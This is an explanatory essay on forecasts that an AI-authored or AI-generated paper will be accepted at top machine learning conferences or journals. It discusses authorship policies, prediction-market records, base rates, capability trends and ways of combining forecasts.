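Who is listed as an author matters even more for the two questions on NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, because all three conferences had barred AI authors by the end of 2025. In its guide for the 2026 meeting, which took full papers until 24 September 2025, ICLR wrote that language models "are not eligible for authorship". ICML used the same words in its 2026 call for papers, last revised in December 2025. In its 2025 policy, NeurIPS let authors use any tool suited to good research but did not let them list a language model as an author.

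ICLR's program chairs also considered the extreme case of a language model producing an entire piece of research. They would still require a human author, "for accountability". ICLR 2026 could therefore have accepted a fully AI-generated paper at its main conference, as long as the paper had a human author and disclosed what the model had done. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for that meeting, made the policy sound stricter, telling Scientific American that the main conference's rules "do not allow submission of purely AI-written papers". The two accounts agree if Sui meant papers without a human author. Otherwise, the chairs' account is more reliable because they wrote the policy.

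In the discussion below Manifold's *Will a paper solely authored by an AI research agent* (2024), a trader quotes the publisher Springer's reason for not accepting AI authors, which is that an author is accountable for the work and a language model can't be. The trader adds that most publishers have explicit policies against AI authors, apart from predatory ones that print almost anything for a fee.

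This objection would apply even to an AI system that wrote papers good enough to win prizes, because the system could still have no way to take responsibility for an error in them. Anyone who forecasts that the rules will change therefore has to expect people either to think differently about responsibility or to make an exception.

In one small sign of change, ICLR's current policy on AI use, which applies to papers submitted in September 2026, does not contain the sentence about eligibility. The omission is weak evidence that the organisers would accept an AI as an author, because they evidently still have people in mind. Under the policy, authors are still responsible for everything in the paper, and the sample disclosure ends with them accepting responsibility for AI-generated content. ICLR also limits each author to 20 papers, which a popular model would soon reach if research teams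 began to list it.

An AI is also unlikely to be listed as an author by accident. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR require every author to have a profile on OpenReview, the website that handles submissions, so somebody would have to register the AI there. ICLR warns that moderators check new profiles without an institutional email address.

If anyone has done so for ICLR 2027, the name is already on the paper, because authors could not add names after 11 September 2026. ICLR will reveal the author lists after it announces decisions on 9 December. The schedule could also cause a dispute over the Metaculus question. If ICLR follows the same calendar a year later, it will accept papers in December 2027, just before the question's deadline, but collect the final versions in February 2028. Whoever resolves the question would then have to decide whether an accepted paper that is public on OpenReview counts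 as "published".

### How an 80% forecast became 63%

In September 2025, 95 Metaculus forecasters gave an 80% chance that a paper with an AI author would appear at one of the three conferences before 2028. By June 2026, there were 118 forecasters and the probability had fallen to 63%, although AI systems had plainly improved in those nine months.

The approach of the deadline could account for almost all of this fall. Suppose the 80% was right, and that the event was equally likely in each month if it had not happened yet. About 27.5 months remained in mid-September 2025, and a 20% chance of getting through all of them without the event implies a monthly chance of about 5.7%. In June 2026 there were 18.5 months left, so the forecast should have been

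1 − 0.2^(18.5/27.5) ≈ 0.66.

Conferences publish their papers in batches, so counting meetings may be more realistic. Seven were due between September 2025 and the end of 2027, and five were still to come in June 2026. The same calculation with 5/7 as the exponent gives 68%. But ICML had already chosen its papers for July 2026, and leaving it out gives 60%. The crowd's 63% is between these two figures.

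Forecasters could therefore have lowered their forecast without becoming more pessimistic about AI. They do seem to have given little weight to nine months of progress, which should have raised the forecast if AI's ability were the main obstacle. The conferences' bans may have offset the effect of that progress as more forecasters learned of them, or the 23 people who joined after September may have been more sceptical than the first 95. The totals aren't enough to choose between these explanations.

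The journal forecasts moved the other way because they have no fixed deadline. Their median date can move earlier if forecasters become more confident in AI, even as months pass without the event. With a deadline such as "before 2028", the event has less time to happen each month, regardless of research progress.

The stranger number is the original 80%, since ICLR's ban was in force that same month and NeurIPS already had one.

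### Multiplying the steps

A rough calculation shows how much the author line should matter. Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that some AI system can produce a good enough paper in time. If it can, there is a 0.6 chance that somebody submits such a paper openly, naming the AI. Reviewers would then find the paper worth accepting with a chance of 0.9, and the organisers would let the AI stay on the author line with a chance of 0.1. These numbers are only illustrative. Each is conditional on the steps before it, so the chance that all four happen is their product:

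0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0486, or about 5%.

Someone with exactly these beliefs should forecast a 5% chance of a listed AI author and a 49% chance of an openly AI-generated paper under human names, which doesn't require the last step.

Progress in AI would hardly change the lower figure. Even if a system could certainly write a good enough paper, the figure would rise only from 4.9% to 5.4%. If instead the chance that the organisers allow an AI author rose from 10% to 50%, the figure would reach 24%.

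Estimating the steps separately is also risky because they affect one another. A conference that announced it would accept AI authors would attract people who want to be first, so an open submission should be more likely in cases where the last step succeeds. Raising that probability from 0.6 to 0.95 for this reason brings the product to 7.7%.

None of these estimates is close to 63%. Even if the organisers were certain to allow an AI author, the other three steps would limit the total probability to 49%. Forecasters could be more optimistic about each step, but they would have to be very optimistic about the rules, because even if the first three steps were certain, the organisers would have to be 63% likely to give permission.

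The product leaves out some ways to get a Yes. The paper need not be AI-generated, and a conference could create a special track for AI authors without changing its general rule. One case among a very large number of papers is also enough. ICLR accepted 5,355 papers in 2026. If one accepted paper in 100,000 listed an AI author that the organisers had missed, the chance of at least one such paper across five meetings of that size would be about 23%. Nobody knows the real rate, and the OpenReview profiles should keep it low.

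Some forecasters may also have misread the question. In its lists of related questions, Metaculus shortens the title to "AI-authored paper published at NeurIPS, ICML, or ICLR before 2028?" Many people would take that to mean a paper that an AI wrote, regardless of who is listed as its author. A forecast of 63% is reasonable for that event.

Manifold's traders have given similar odds on AI-generated papers. In February 2026, the markets listed beside Manifold's *When will the average number of submissions to top AI conferences* gave a 60% chance of an AI-generated paper at more than one top machine learning conference by 2027, 72% by 2028 and 83% by 2030. The titles presumably mean that at least two conferences each accept a different AI-generated paper, because ICLR and ICML both refuse work that another conference has already published. The 2028 odds were also 72% in January 2025, before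 the results from Sakana AI, Autoscience and Intology. Either traders expected that sort of progress, or few of them had looked at the market since.

Another pair of Manifold markets covered AI's contribution to mathematics papers and its credit as a co-author separately. In February 2026, traders gave a 93% chance that AI would contribute as much as a present-day co-author to a real mathematics paper before 2028. In April 2025, they had given a 37% chance that an AI would co-author a mathematics paper in a reputable journal before the end of 2026. The second market's earlier deadline and older forecast explain part of the gap. But given the 93% forecast for contribution, at least some traders probably also took the journals' rules into account.

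### The markets that reached their deadlines

Kalshi's contract on whether an AI would be listed as an author in 2025 has the clearest result. Trading began on 17 June 2025 and reached $30,382 by the time Kalshi settled the contract as No. On the conferences' usual calendar, ICLR had met by June, ICML had chosen its papers and NeurIPS had closed its submissions. An AI author would have had to be on a paper already submitted, so the outcome was practically fixed before trading began.

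Traders couldn't check this directly because NeurIPS was still hiding its author lists from reviewers and the public. Kalshi bans trading by the conferences' employees and by anyone with material nonpublic information, presumably including a researcher who had just submitted a paper with an AI co-author. The traders' forecast can't be scored from the amount traded, because scoring requires the price, which shows the probability they gave.

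Manifold had a broader market with the same deadline, *Will a Large Language Model be listed as an author*. It counted any peer-reviewed publication except preprints, in a venue that the market's creator considered reputable. The price was 33% with 35 traders in January 2025 and 30% with 37 traders in April. Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, which lists markets by creator, shows this one as resolved, with 42 traders and a last price of 5%.

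The last price of 5% very probably means the market resolved No, because traders usually have a good idea of the answer by the deadline. The last price doesn't always make the outcome clear, though, and Accrue lists other resolved markets that ended at 59% and 67%. If this one did resolve No, the squared error is 0.109 for the January forecast and 0.090 for the April one, both better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

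Even so, on a literal reading, the 48 papers at Agents4Science could satisfy a market about language models as authors of peer-reviewed papers. A No is also defensible if a new one-day online conference doesn't count as reputable, so a trader in April who correctly predicted the papers could still have lost money. The market's creator reserved the decision about what counts as reputable, but a note on the page in January said that Manifold would manage and resolve the question.

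### When traders disagree about what counts

The argument over ChatGPT's credit on a medical paper shows how people can confuse a claim about authorship with a claim about who wrote the text. Manifold's *Will a published research paper be revealed to have been written* required a paper that was more than 90% AI-written, in a reputable journal that had normal peer review and was not "pay to publish", by the end of 2024. If the exact human contribution was unknown, widespread press reports that an AI had written the paper would be enough. At one point the market had 39 traders and a price of 75%.

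One trader suggested that this had already happened. Researchers had tested ChatGPT on the United States Medical Licensing Exam and listed it as an author in their December 2022 preprint. Nature covered the resulting debate about AI authorship, and the journal PLOS Digital Health later published the paper after peer review. Another trader asked in reply whether ChatGPT had written more than 90% of the paper.

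That was the right question to ask, because the researchers could have credited ChatGPT for a few paragraphs. But the objection was weaker than it should have been, because the market's rules accepted press reports as evidence. Reports that a chatbot was listed as an author could easily have turned into reports that it had written a paper, and under the rules that mistake would then have counted as evidence.

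The traders also disagreed about the journal. The trader who proposed a Yes argued that PLOS Digital Health was reputable and not pay-to-publish. The second claim depends on what "pay-to-publish" means, because many respectable open-access journals charge authors a fee once they accept a paper. Another trader thought the requirement set a very low bar, since plenty of journals that meet it would publish a poor AI-written paper.

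Manifold's market on language models listed as authors excluded preprints, so only the author line in the journal could count, not the credit on the ChatGPT paper's December 2022 version. The paper could therefore be a candidate in both markets and fail each for a different reason.

Stricter wording causes problems too. Manifold's *By the end of 2028 will AI be able to write* is about an article in a prestigious philosophy journal that an AI must write without human help, suggestions or commentary. A trader objected that nobody can get a particular kind of article from an AI without telling it what to write. The reply was that a command to write a paper meeting the criteria would not count as help, but advice on how to write it would. Zochi's paper would fail under that standard. Sakana's would be harder to judge, because its researchers did not edit the text but chose among finished manuscripts.

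The market on a paper with an AI as its sole author also requires the paper to appear in a peer-reviewed journal and collect at least 100 citations from other peer-reviewed papers by the end of 2025. In October 2025, it stood at 5% with 46 traders. Very few papers of any kind get that many citations within about a year, so the low probability could reflect the citation requirement as much as doubts about AI.

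Its traders argued about whether a sole AI author is possible. One pointed out that a person has to answer the editors and vouch for the results, and said that this person should be an author. Another replied that an AI company could have an employee handle the correspondence and leave that person's name off, to show what its system can do alone. The company might also submit the paper under an invented name and reveal the truth later. The first trader called this a publicity stunt that violates academic ethics. It would also be a risky way to win the market, since the journal could retract the paper and the market's criteria don't cover retractions.

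Besiroglu's market avoids most of these problems by letting one expert, Litt, decide the outcome and by not requiring submission to a journal. But traders must forecast Litt's judgement as well as AI's mathematical ability. Litt has said that it is unclear how the market should resolve if AI can write excellent papers in some parts of number theory but not others. One trader worried that a company might claim success while hiding a lot of human guidance, a problem similar to that of human help in the 2025 papers.

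### How much such small crowds can show

| Question | Dated forecasts | People | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: AI-written paper in a top-50 journal | Median June 2029 (January 2025), September 2028 (August and November 2025), November 2027 (June 2026) | 22–23 | Open in June 2026 |
| Metaculus: program as an author in the *Annals of Mathematics* | Median May 2030 (January 2025), November 2029 (August 2025), December 2028 (June 2026) | 29–32 | Open in June 2026 |
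| Metaculus: AI author at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR before 2028 | 80% (September 2025), 63% (June 2026) | 95–118 | Open in June 2026 |
| Kalshi: AI author at the same conferences in 2025 | Price not included in the final record | Not stated | No |
| Manifold: language model as an author of a peer-reviewed paper by the end of 2025 | 33% (January 2025), 30% (April 2025), last price 5% | 35–42 | Resolved, very probably No |
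| Manifold: AI as sole author, with 100 citations by the end of 2025 | 5% (October 2025) | 46 | Deadline passed |
| Besiroglu: AI able to write *Annals*-quality papers by March 2030 | 63% (April 2026) | 293 | Open in April 2026 |

The median of only 23 forecasts is an imprecise measure even of what forecasters think. If the 23 people were a random sample from a larger pool of similar people, the range from the 7th to the 17th forecast, in order of date, would contain the pool's median about 96% of the time. That range covers roughly the middle half of the group, so on a question where forecasts differ by years, another 23 forecasters could produce a median that is years earlier or later. For a group of 118, the corresponding range is considerably narrower, from about the 49th forecast to the 70th. But forecasters aren't a random sample, because they choose which questions to answer, and those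 who answer questions about AI authors may expect more from AI than forecasters in general.

Small crowds can also leave forecasts out of date. In June 2026, the Metaculus estimate for when the online forum LessWrong would first select an AI-written post for its curated list, based on 14 forecasters, was still 4 September 2025, nine months earlier. The date that 23 forecasters gave for widely available AI book summaries had passed three months earlier. Either those events had happened and nobody had resolved the questions, or the forecasters had stopped paying attention. The top-50 journal question has a similarly small crowd, but its forecast changed between November and June, so at least some of its forecasters were still active.

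The resolved markets provide very little evidence about forecasting skill. In January 2025, Manifold's traders gave Yes a 33% chance, and therefore No a 67% chance. A more sceptical forecaster who gave Yes 5% would have put No at 95%, so the No result favors the sceptic by a factor of only 1.4. Kalshi's No adds hardly any evidence, because the same bans on AI authors affected both markets in the same year.

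These results are also almost no evidence of how well crowds predict what AI can do. The main surprise of 2025 was that systems could get papers accepted at a workshop and possibly a main conference, and none of the resolved markets measured that. Zochi's paper would have tested a market on whether a leading conference would accept a disclosed AI-generated paper by the end of 2025, although traders would probably have argued about who answered the reviewers.

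## What past cases do forecasters compare these milestones with?

Forecasters often start with a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to give a starting probability. If a conference accepted 27 of the last 100 comparable submissions, the starting probability for the next one is 27%. The forecaster then adjusts that probability for anything unusual about the new submission.

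An event that has never happened needs a different calculation, since a forecast of 0% would be too confident. One method, Laplace's rule of succession, adds an imaginary success and an imaginary failure to the record, so after n years without the event, the chance that it happens in the next year is 1/(n + 2). By the end of 2025, no leading journal was known to have published an AI-generated paper. Counting from 1956, when a program first proved theorems in logic, gives 70 years of failures and a 1.4% chance for the next year. Counting from 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, gives three years of failures and a 20% chance.

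Forecasters disagree mostly because they choose different comparisons. They have compared AI publication with ordinary submissions, the upward trend in AI systems' abilities, earlier mathematics done by computer, and past predictions about AI, many of which failed.

### Acceptance rates

Acceptance rates are the easiest class to count.

| Venue | Submitted | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results | 43 | Not stated | 70% |
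| ICLR 2025, main conference | 11,603 | 3,704 | 32% |
| ICLR 2026, main conference | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27% |
| ICML 2026, main conference | 24,661 | 6,552 | 27% |
| NeurIPS 2025, main track | 21,575 | 5,290 | 25% |
| *Science*, about five years from 2015 | 68,047 | 4,181 | 6% |

These rates can change quickly. ICLR's fact sheet (2026) shows a fall of five percentage points in a year when submissions rose 68%. ICML's counts (2026) give nearly the same rate. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes the conference's rate as on par with previous years.

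Science and Humanity Lab's *Five years of submissions to Science and Science Advances* breaks down the 6% acceptance rate for *Science* by stage. Editors rejected 31% of manuscripts immediately. A board of several hundred outside scientists scored the rest after a quick look, and editors then rejected another 52% of the original total. Only 17% reached peer reviewers, and the journal accepted 35% of those. The base rate for "passing peer review" at *Science* is therefore 35% for papers that reach reviewers and 6% for all submissions. Editors would most likely reject an AI-generated manuscript before peer review.

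An average can also be a poor guide to a particular submission. In the same data, papers from top-ranked institutions had an acceptance rate of 11.6% and those from the lowest-ranked 3.4%, according to CORDIS's *The truth about getting published in science*. The papers may have differed in quality, so the gap need not reflect bias. At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author qualified to review for the conference. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the others at about half the usual rate, according to ICLR's explanation of its new submission limits. On those figures, a paper from this group had roughly a 12% chance of acceptance, less than half the conference average of 27%. The lower figure is a better starting point for forecasting the chances of a newcomer with a paper-writing program.

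Unlike these classes, the disclosed cases from 2025 consist of AI-generated papers. Where the number of attempts is known, Sakana AI, Autoscience and Intology had five successes in eight submissions. This rate is almost certainly too high, because a company whose papers all failed would have had little reason to announce it. The organisers of Agents4Science counted rejections too, so its acceptance rate avoids this problem. It accepted about 12% of the submissions in which AI had done nearly everything, although AI reviewers did the first round of selection.

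### One success among many attempts

A "first" requires only one acceptance, however many submissions fail. If each submission has probability p of acceptance and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one acceptance is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each submission independently has a 5% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one is accepted is 14% with three submissions, 64% with twenty and 92% with fifty. It passes 50% at 14 submissions, or at 69 if each has only a 1% chance. The first acceptance could therefore come while AI-generated papers are still much worse than the average submission, and a forecaster who considers only whether a typical AI paper is good enough will expect it too late.

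The calculation wrongly assumes that the outcomes for papers from one system are independent. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a flaw reviewers will always catch, and that without the flaw each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance. The average chance per paper is still 5%, and the chance that at least one of three submissions is accepted is still 14%. But with fifty submissions that chance is only 50%, and another thousand would barely raise it, because if the system has the flaw, every paper is rejected.

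An AI system can repeat the same flaw across its papers. Lu and colleagues list underdeveloped ideas, wrong implementations, duplicated figures and inaccurate citations among The AI Scientist's common failures. Since ICLR rejects any paper with a confirmed invented reference, a system that invents one in most of its manuscripts would have most of them rejected for the same reason. Companies that build on the same few language models also share weaknesses, so fifty papers from ten companies are not fifty independent attempts. If a venue banned AI-generated work, all such submissions there would fail together.

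Venues also partly control the number of attempts. For its 2027 meeting, ICLR allows each author at most one paper with no qualified reviewer among its authors, and rejects excess submissions at random. A newcomer with a 5% chance per paper therefore gets one attempt and a 5% chance overall. Established researchers can each appear on 20 papers, so five of them could in principle submit 100 by putting one of their names on each. This would hurt their reputations, because ICLR publishes rejected papers with their authors' names.

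Sakana AI's researchers chose among manuscripts before submission instead of submitting them all. This selection raises each submission's chance of acceptance (p) rather than the number of submissions (n), and it means that the papers reviewers receive aren't typical of the AI system's output.

### From rising scores to accepted papers

Forecasters can also extend a trend line rather than count past cases, a method that has matched or beaten human forecasters on some AI questions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) gives chess as the model example. In their 1995 textbook on AI, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line, which correctly showed a program overtaking Garry Kasparov in 1997. That forecast looked only two years ahead, and it relied on a rating scale shared by people and programs,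 which research papers don't have.

The closest comparison may be the "time horizon" used by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole series since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024.

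Turning this into a forecast requires an assumption about how long a paper takes, such as three months of full-time work, or about 500 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026, at 16 hours or more. Getting from 16 to 500 hours takes about five doublings. Models would reach 500 hours in late 2028 if each doubling takes 196 days, or in mid-2027 if each takes 89 days.

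The same calculation would have failed badly in early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, had a horizon of about one hour, nine doublings short of 500 hours. At the long-run rate, a forecaster would have expected an AI-generated paper at a main conference in late 2029, but ACL accepted Zochi's in 2025. One reason is that research systems divide the work into short steps and can retry those that fail, so no single step has to take 500 hours. People also checked Zochi's results and answered its reviewers. And many accepted papers may contain far less than 500 hours of work. METR's data don't show what horizon a system needs to produce a paper, and any estimate of it is much less certain than the doubling time.

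The latest part of the curve is also the least reliable. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the strongest models were completing almost all of its tasks, even after METR had enlarged the set. METR also measures some models late or not at all.

Another trend is how long AI systems take to go from their first few correct answers on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, to a nearly perfect score. Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, took about 14 months. The best score was around 5% at its launch in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later solved 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, according to its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored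 97.6%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

The final score is on a corrected set of 43 problems, so it isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. OpenAI funded the benchmark and could see 28 of the 48 problems in the earlier set. This access does not seem to explain the rise in scores, at least up to GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others. Epoch AI did not find this difference statistically significant.

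If AI publication followed the same path, isolated acceptances in 2025 would lead to routine ones by 2027. The comparison may not hold, because a benchmark problem has a known answer, while a research paper has to raise a question worth asking. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested AI systems on 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them on a budget of $300 per problem, despite its nearly perfect score on Tier 4.

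But this overstates the gap between tests and publishable research. Bloom selected the 68 from 652 open problems for their difficulty and mathematical interest. Experts had failed to solve them for decades, and very few ICLR or ACL papers have to solve anything so hard. The budget was also small for research. Bloom estimates in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* that AI had already solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre elsewhere. The 3% result counts against forecasts about the *Annals of Mathematics*, but it is weak evidence about a conference that accepts a quarter of its submissions.

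Even the Erdős problems are easier to check than ordinary research, because Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, can confirm a solution. Reviewers also have to judge whether a result matters. ICLR calls that judgement "entirely subjective" and considers current AI systems to have poor taste in research questions. Developers can train a system against a proof checker, but they have no equally reliable signal for significance. This is a good reason to expect slower progress on getting papers accepted than on test scores. Similarly, Lu and colleagues cite METR's seven-month doubling time as a sign that problems with writing and debugging code may soon disappear, but are unsure whether AI can make great conceptual leaps.

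Acceptance at a conference with limited space also depends on the other submissions, whereas a model's benchmark score doesn't fall when other models improve. As more authors use AI to write better papers, the standard for acceptance rises, so an AI-generated paper good enough to get in in 2025 might be rejected two years later.

### When computers first contributed to mathematics

In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw completed the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in formal logic. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, and one of its proofs was more elegant than the original. In her history *Machines Who Think* (1979), Pamela McCorduck relates that the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected a paper that listed the program as a co-author. The journal said a new proof of an elementary theorem was not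 notable enough, and the program's authorship apparently played no part in the decision. This account relies largely on the recollections of those involved, so the exact reason is uncertain. If the account is right, the first attempt to list an AI author failed because the result was not significant enough, which is also a weakness ICLR finds in AI-generated papers seventy years later.

Four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this, the four-colour theorem, in 1976 by reducing it to well over a thousand special cases, which a computer checked. The proof was published the next year, listing only human authors. Some mathematicians were unhappy with it because nobody could verify all the cases by hand, but a journal accepted it. It would not count as an AI-generated paper, since humans devised the strategy and wrote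 the text.

The Robbins conjecture is a closer match. It is the claim that three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false, and it had been open since the 1930s. In 1996 EQP, a general theorem-proving program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, found a proof after about eight days of computing. *Solution of the Robbins Problem* (1997) states that the program proved the theorem, but lists McCune as the only author.

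Doron Zeilberger, by contrast, credits his computer as an author under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad, from the Hebrew for the "3" and "1" in its model number. In 1990, the *Journal of Combinatorial Theory*, a respected mathematics journal, published "A Very Short Proof of Dixon's Theorem" with Ekhad as the sole author. That was 32 years before Metaculus asked when an AI-written paper would appear in a leading one.

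These cases suggest that what a machine contributes is nearly unrelated to whether it is listed as an author. EQP did the decisive work on a famous problem but was not listed, while Ekhad was listed as sole author because Zeilberger wanted it and an editor agreed. Ekhad's case makes a listed AI author seem more likely, because one determined person was enough. But the precedent is out of date, because publishers had no explicit policies on machine authorship in 1990 and most have since banned AI authors.

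The cases are much less useful for forecasting AI-generated papers. There are only four, historians remember them because they are striking, and nobody has counted the programs that failed to prove anything. In each case, people also chose the problem and wrote the text. Programs became able to do those parts too in 2025.

### How earlier predictions about AI turned out

In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. They also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion by then, unless the rules barred it from competition.

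Neither prediction had come true by 1968. IBM's Deep Blue computer beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, 39 years after the prediction. The theorem prediction was eight or 28 years late, depending on how much human help one allows. The four-colour theorem was proved with a computer's help after 18 years, but people devised the proof. A program found a proof of the Robbins conjecture itself after 38 years, though some mathematicians would say the result wasn't important enough. The same ambiguity about human help affects Zochi's paper. The chess prediction sensibly made an exception in case the rules barred computers from competing. Forecasters who gave a high probability to an AI author at NeurIPS would have benefited from a similar exception, because the organisers have ruled out AI authors.

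Chess also lets us compare forecasting methods. Simon and Newell relied on their judgement and were wrong by 29 years, while Russell and Norvig extended a curve and were right. The comparison is not quite fair, because Simon and Newell were forecasting ten years ahead with almost no data, while Russell and Norvig were forecasting two years ahead with thirty years of data.

Two famous predictions are too few to establish a failure rate. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala assembled a larger sample in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). From 257 predictions about AI, they took the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI and reduced each to a single year. Predictions most often put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Those whose dates had passed looked much like those still open, which suggests that later forecasters had learned little from earlier failures. Armstrong and Sotala also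 reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'.

That last finding came from a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, identified the error in 2016, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The study therefore doesn't show that expertise is useless, although people still cite it for that.

The pattern of 15 to 25 years still holds, but the sample has other problems. People who publish a date for human-level AI probably have more dramatic views than those who don't. Reducing a vague statement to one year takes judgement, and a range from 2020 to 2060 means something quite different from a single prediction of 2040. Timing also distorts the count of failures, because a prediction of human-level AI by 2000 failed on 1 January 2001, while one for 2060 can't yet be shown wrong. Until human-level AI arrives, every prediction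 that has failed was too early, even if the whole set is well balanced.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues agree that most past AI forecasts did poorly and suggest that vague targets were part of the reason, since "machine intelligence" has no measure comparable to a chess rating. If they are right, a forecast about acceptance at a named conference should do better than the 95 earlier forecasts, because the conference publishes its decisions. The old record is a reason to distrust a confident early date from someone promoting a system, but it gives little reason to add twenty years to every forecast. A forecaster who had done that in 2024 would have missed every milestone reached in 2025.

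### An AI-generated paper in a leading journal by the end of 2027

Suppose somebody in the middle of 2026 wants the probability that a leading journal will publish an openly AI-generated paper before 2028.

Starting from acceptance rates, they might use the 3.4% for the lowest-ranked institutions, on the grounds that an AI system has no reputation to help it. They also need the number of attempts. Nature took eight and a half months from receiving the article on The AI Scientist to publishing it, so a manuscript on a similar schedule would have to reach the journal by about April 2027. If five teams make a serious, open attempt by then, the chance of at least one success is

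1 − 0.966⁵ ≈ 0.16.

Using benchmarks as the comparison gives a very different forecast. Zochi's paper reached a main conference in 2025. If AI publication saturates within two years, as Sarma and colleagues say benchmarks often do, systems will routinely write papers at that level during 2027, and some should be good enough for a journal. Sarma and colleagues don't give a figure for "often". If it means three times in four, and journals follow conferences without much delay, the probability is 75%.

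Two reasonable comparisons therefore give probabilities of 16% and 75% for the same event. The Metaculus crowd's median date of 12 November 2027 for the top 50 journals implies slightly more than 50%. The average of the two comparisons is 46%, so the crowd's forecast looks like a compromise between them, though forecasters may not have calculated it that way.

Most of the gap comes from the number of attempts. With fifty independent attempts instead of five, the acceptance-rate method gives 82%, which is higher than the benchmark figure. Fifty is plausible because the question covers fifty journals and AI use is spreading quickly in some fields. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in August 2026, 25% of mathematics preprints on arXiv acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution.

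Mathematicians who get a substantial contribution from AI but supply some of the ideas themselves will submit the result as their own work with AI assistance, so those papers don't count as attempts. The attempts that count come from people who want to show that a system can do all the work for a paper, can recognise a result that a leading journal would want, and are willing to tell the editor that AI produced it. In 2025 only a few companies were announcing work of this kind, and they were aiming at conferences. Unless many more teams start submitting to journals by the spring of 2027, the estimate should be closer to 16% than to 75%.

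## How are the predictions collected and combined?

Forecasters often give very different probabilities for the same event, so anyone who publishes a single group forecast has to choose how to combine them. The wording of the question also affects the result, and rewards for accuracy can too. Surveys, expert panels, forecasting platforms and markets differ in all three respects.

### Combining three forecasts

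Suppose three people give an event a 5%, a 20% and an 80% chance. The median is the middle forecast, 20%. The mean is their sum divided by three, 35%. Another method works with odds, the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Here the odds are 0.053, 0.25 and 4. Their product is 0.053, and its cube root, the geometric mean, is 0.375. Converting back to a probability gives

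0.375 / (1 + 0.375) ≈ 27%.

| Method | Combined forecast | Squared error if it happens | Squared error if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 27% | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Mean | 35% | 0.42 | 0.12 |

The mean scores best if the event happens and the median if it doesn't, so one outcome can't settle which method is better.

The methods differ most in how they treat extreme forecasts. If the most sceptical person says 0.5% instead of 5%, the median stays at 20% and the mean falls only to 33.5%, but the geometric mean of the odds falls to 15%. If that person says 0%, the geometric mean falls to zero, whatever the others think. This is reasonable if the sceptic has excellent evidence, but badly misleading if they entered zero without much thought.

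All three methods give a result between the lowest and highest forecasts, but sometimes the right answer lies outside that range. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of independent evidence that raises their forecast to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Somebody who had all three pieces would multiply the odds, get 12.7 to 1, and forecast 93%. If all three had instead read the same article, the right answer would still be 70%. Some organisers therefore push the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%, but they have to guess how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. For questions about AI, the overlap is probably large, since forecasters follow much the same news.

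### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey comes from AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, all of whom had published in the previous year at one of six venues, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Each researcher was asked when AI would be able to do four of 39 tasks, so each task received about 250 answers. One of the tasks was to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. The forecasts are therefore about ability, which a system could have before any conference accepted its work.

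The survey asked about dates in two ways. Half of the respondents got the "fixed years" version of the question and gave the probability that AI would reach the milestone within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half got the "fixed probabilities" version and gave the number of years until that probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's three points to get a full forecast. This is a smooth curve that rises from 0% towards 100%, with a shape set by two adjustable numbers. They then averaged everyone's curves year by year. People usually quote the year in which this average reaches 50%.

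The two formats should give the same answer, but asking about fixed years produces later dates. For "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the 50% date was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 years away with fixed years. The gap also appears in the raw answers, before any curve-fitting. People who gave the time until a 50% chance had a median answer of 20 years. Those who gave the probability after 20 years had a median answer of 30%, and their median reached 50% only at 40 years. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

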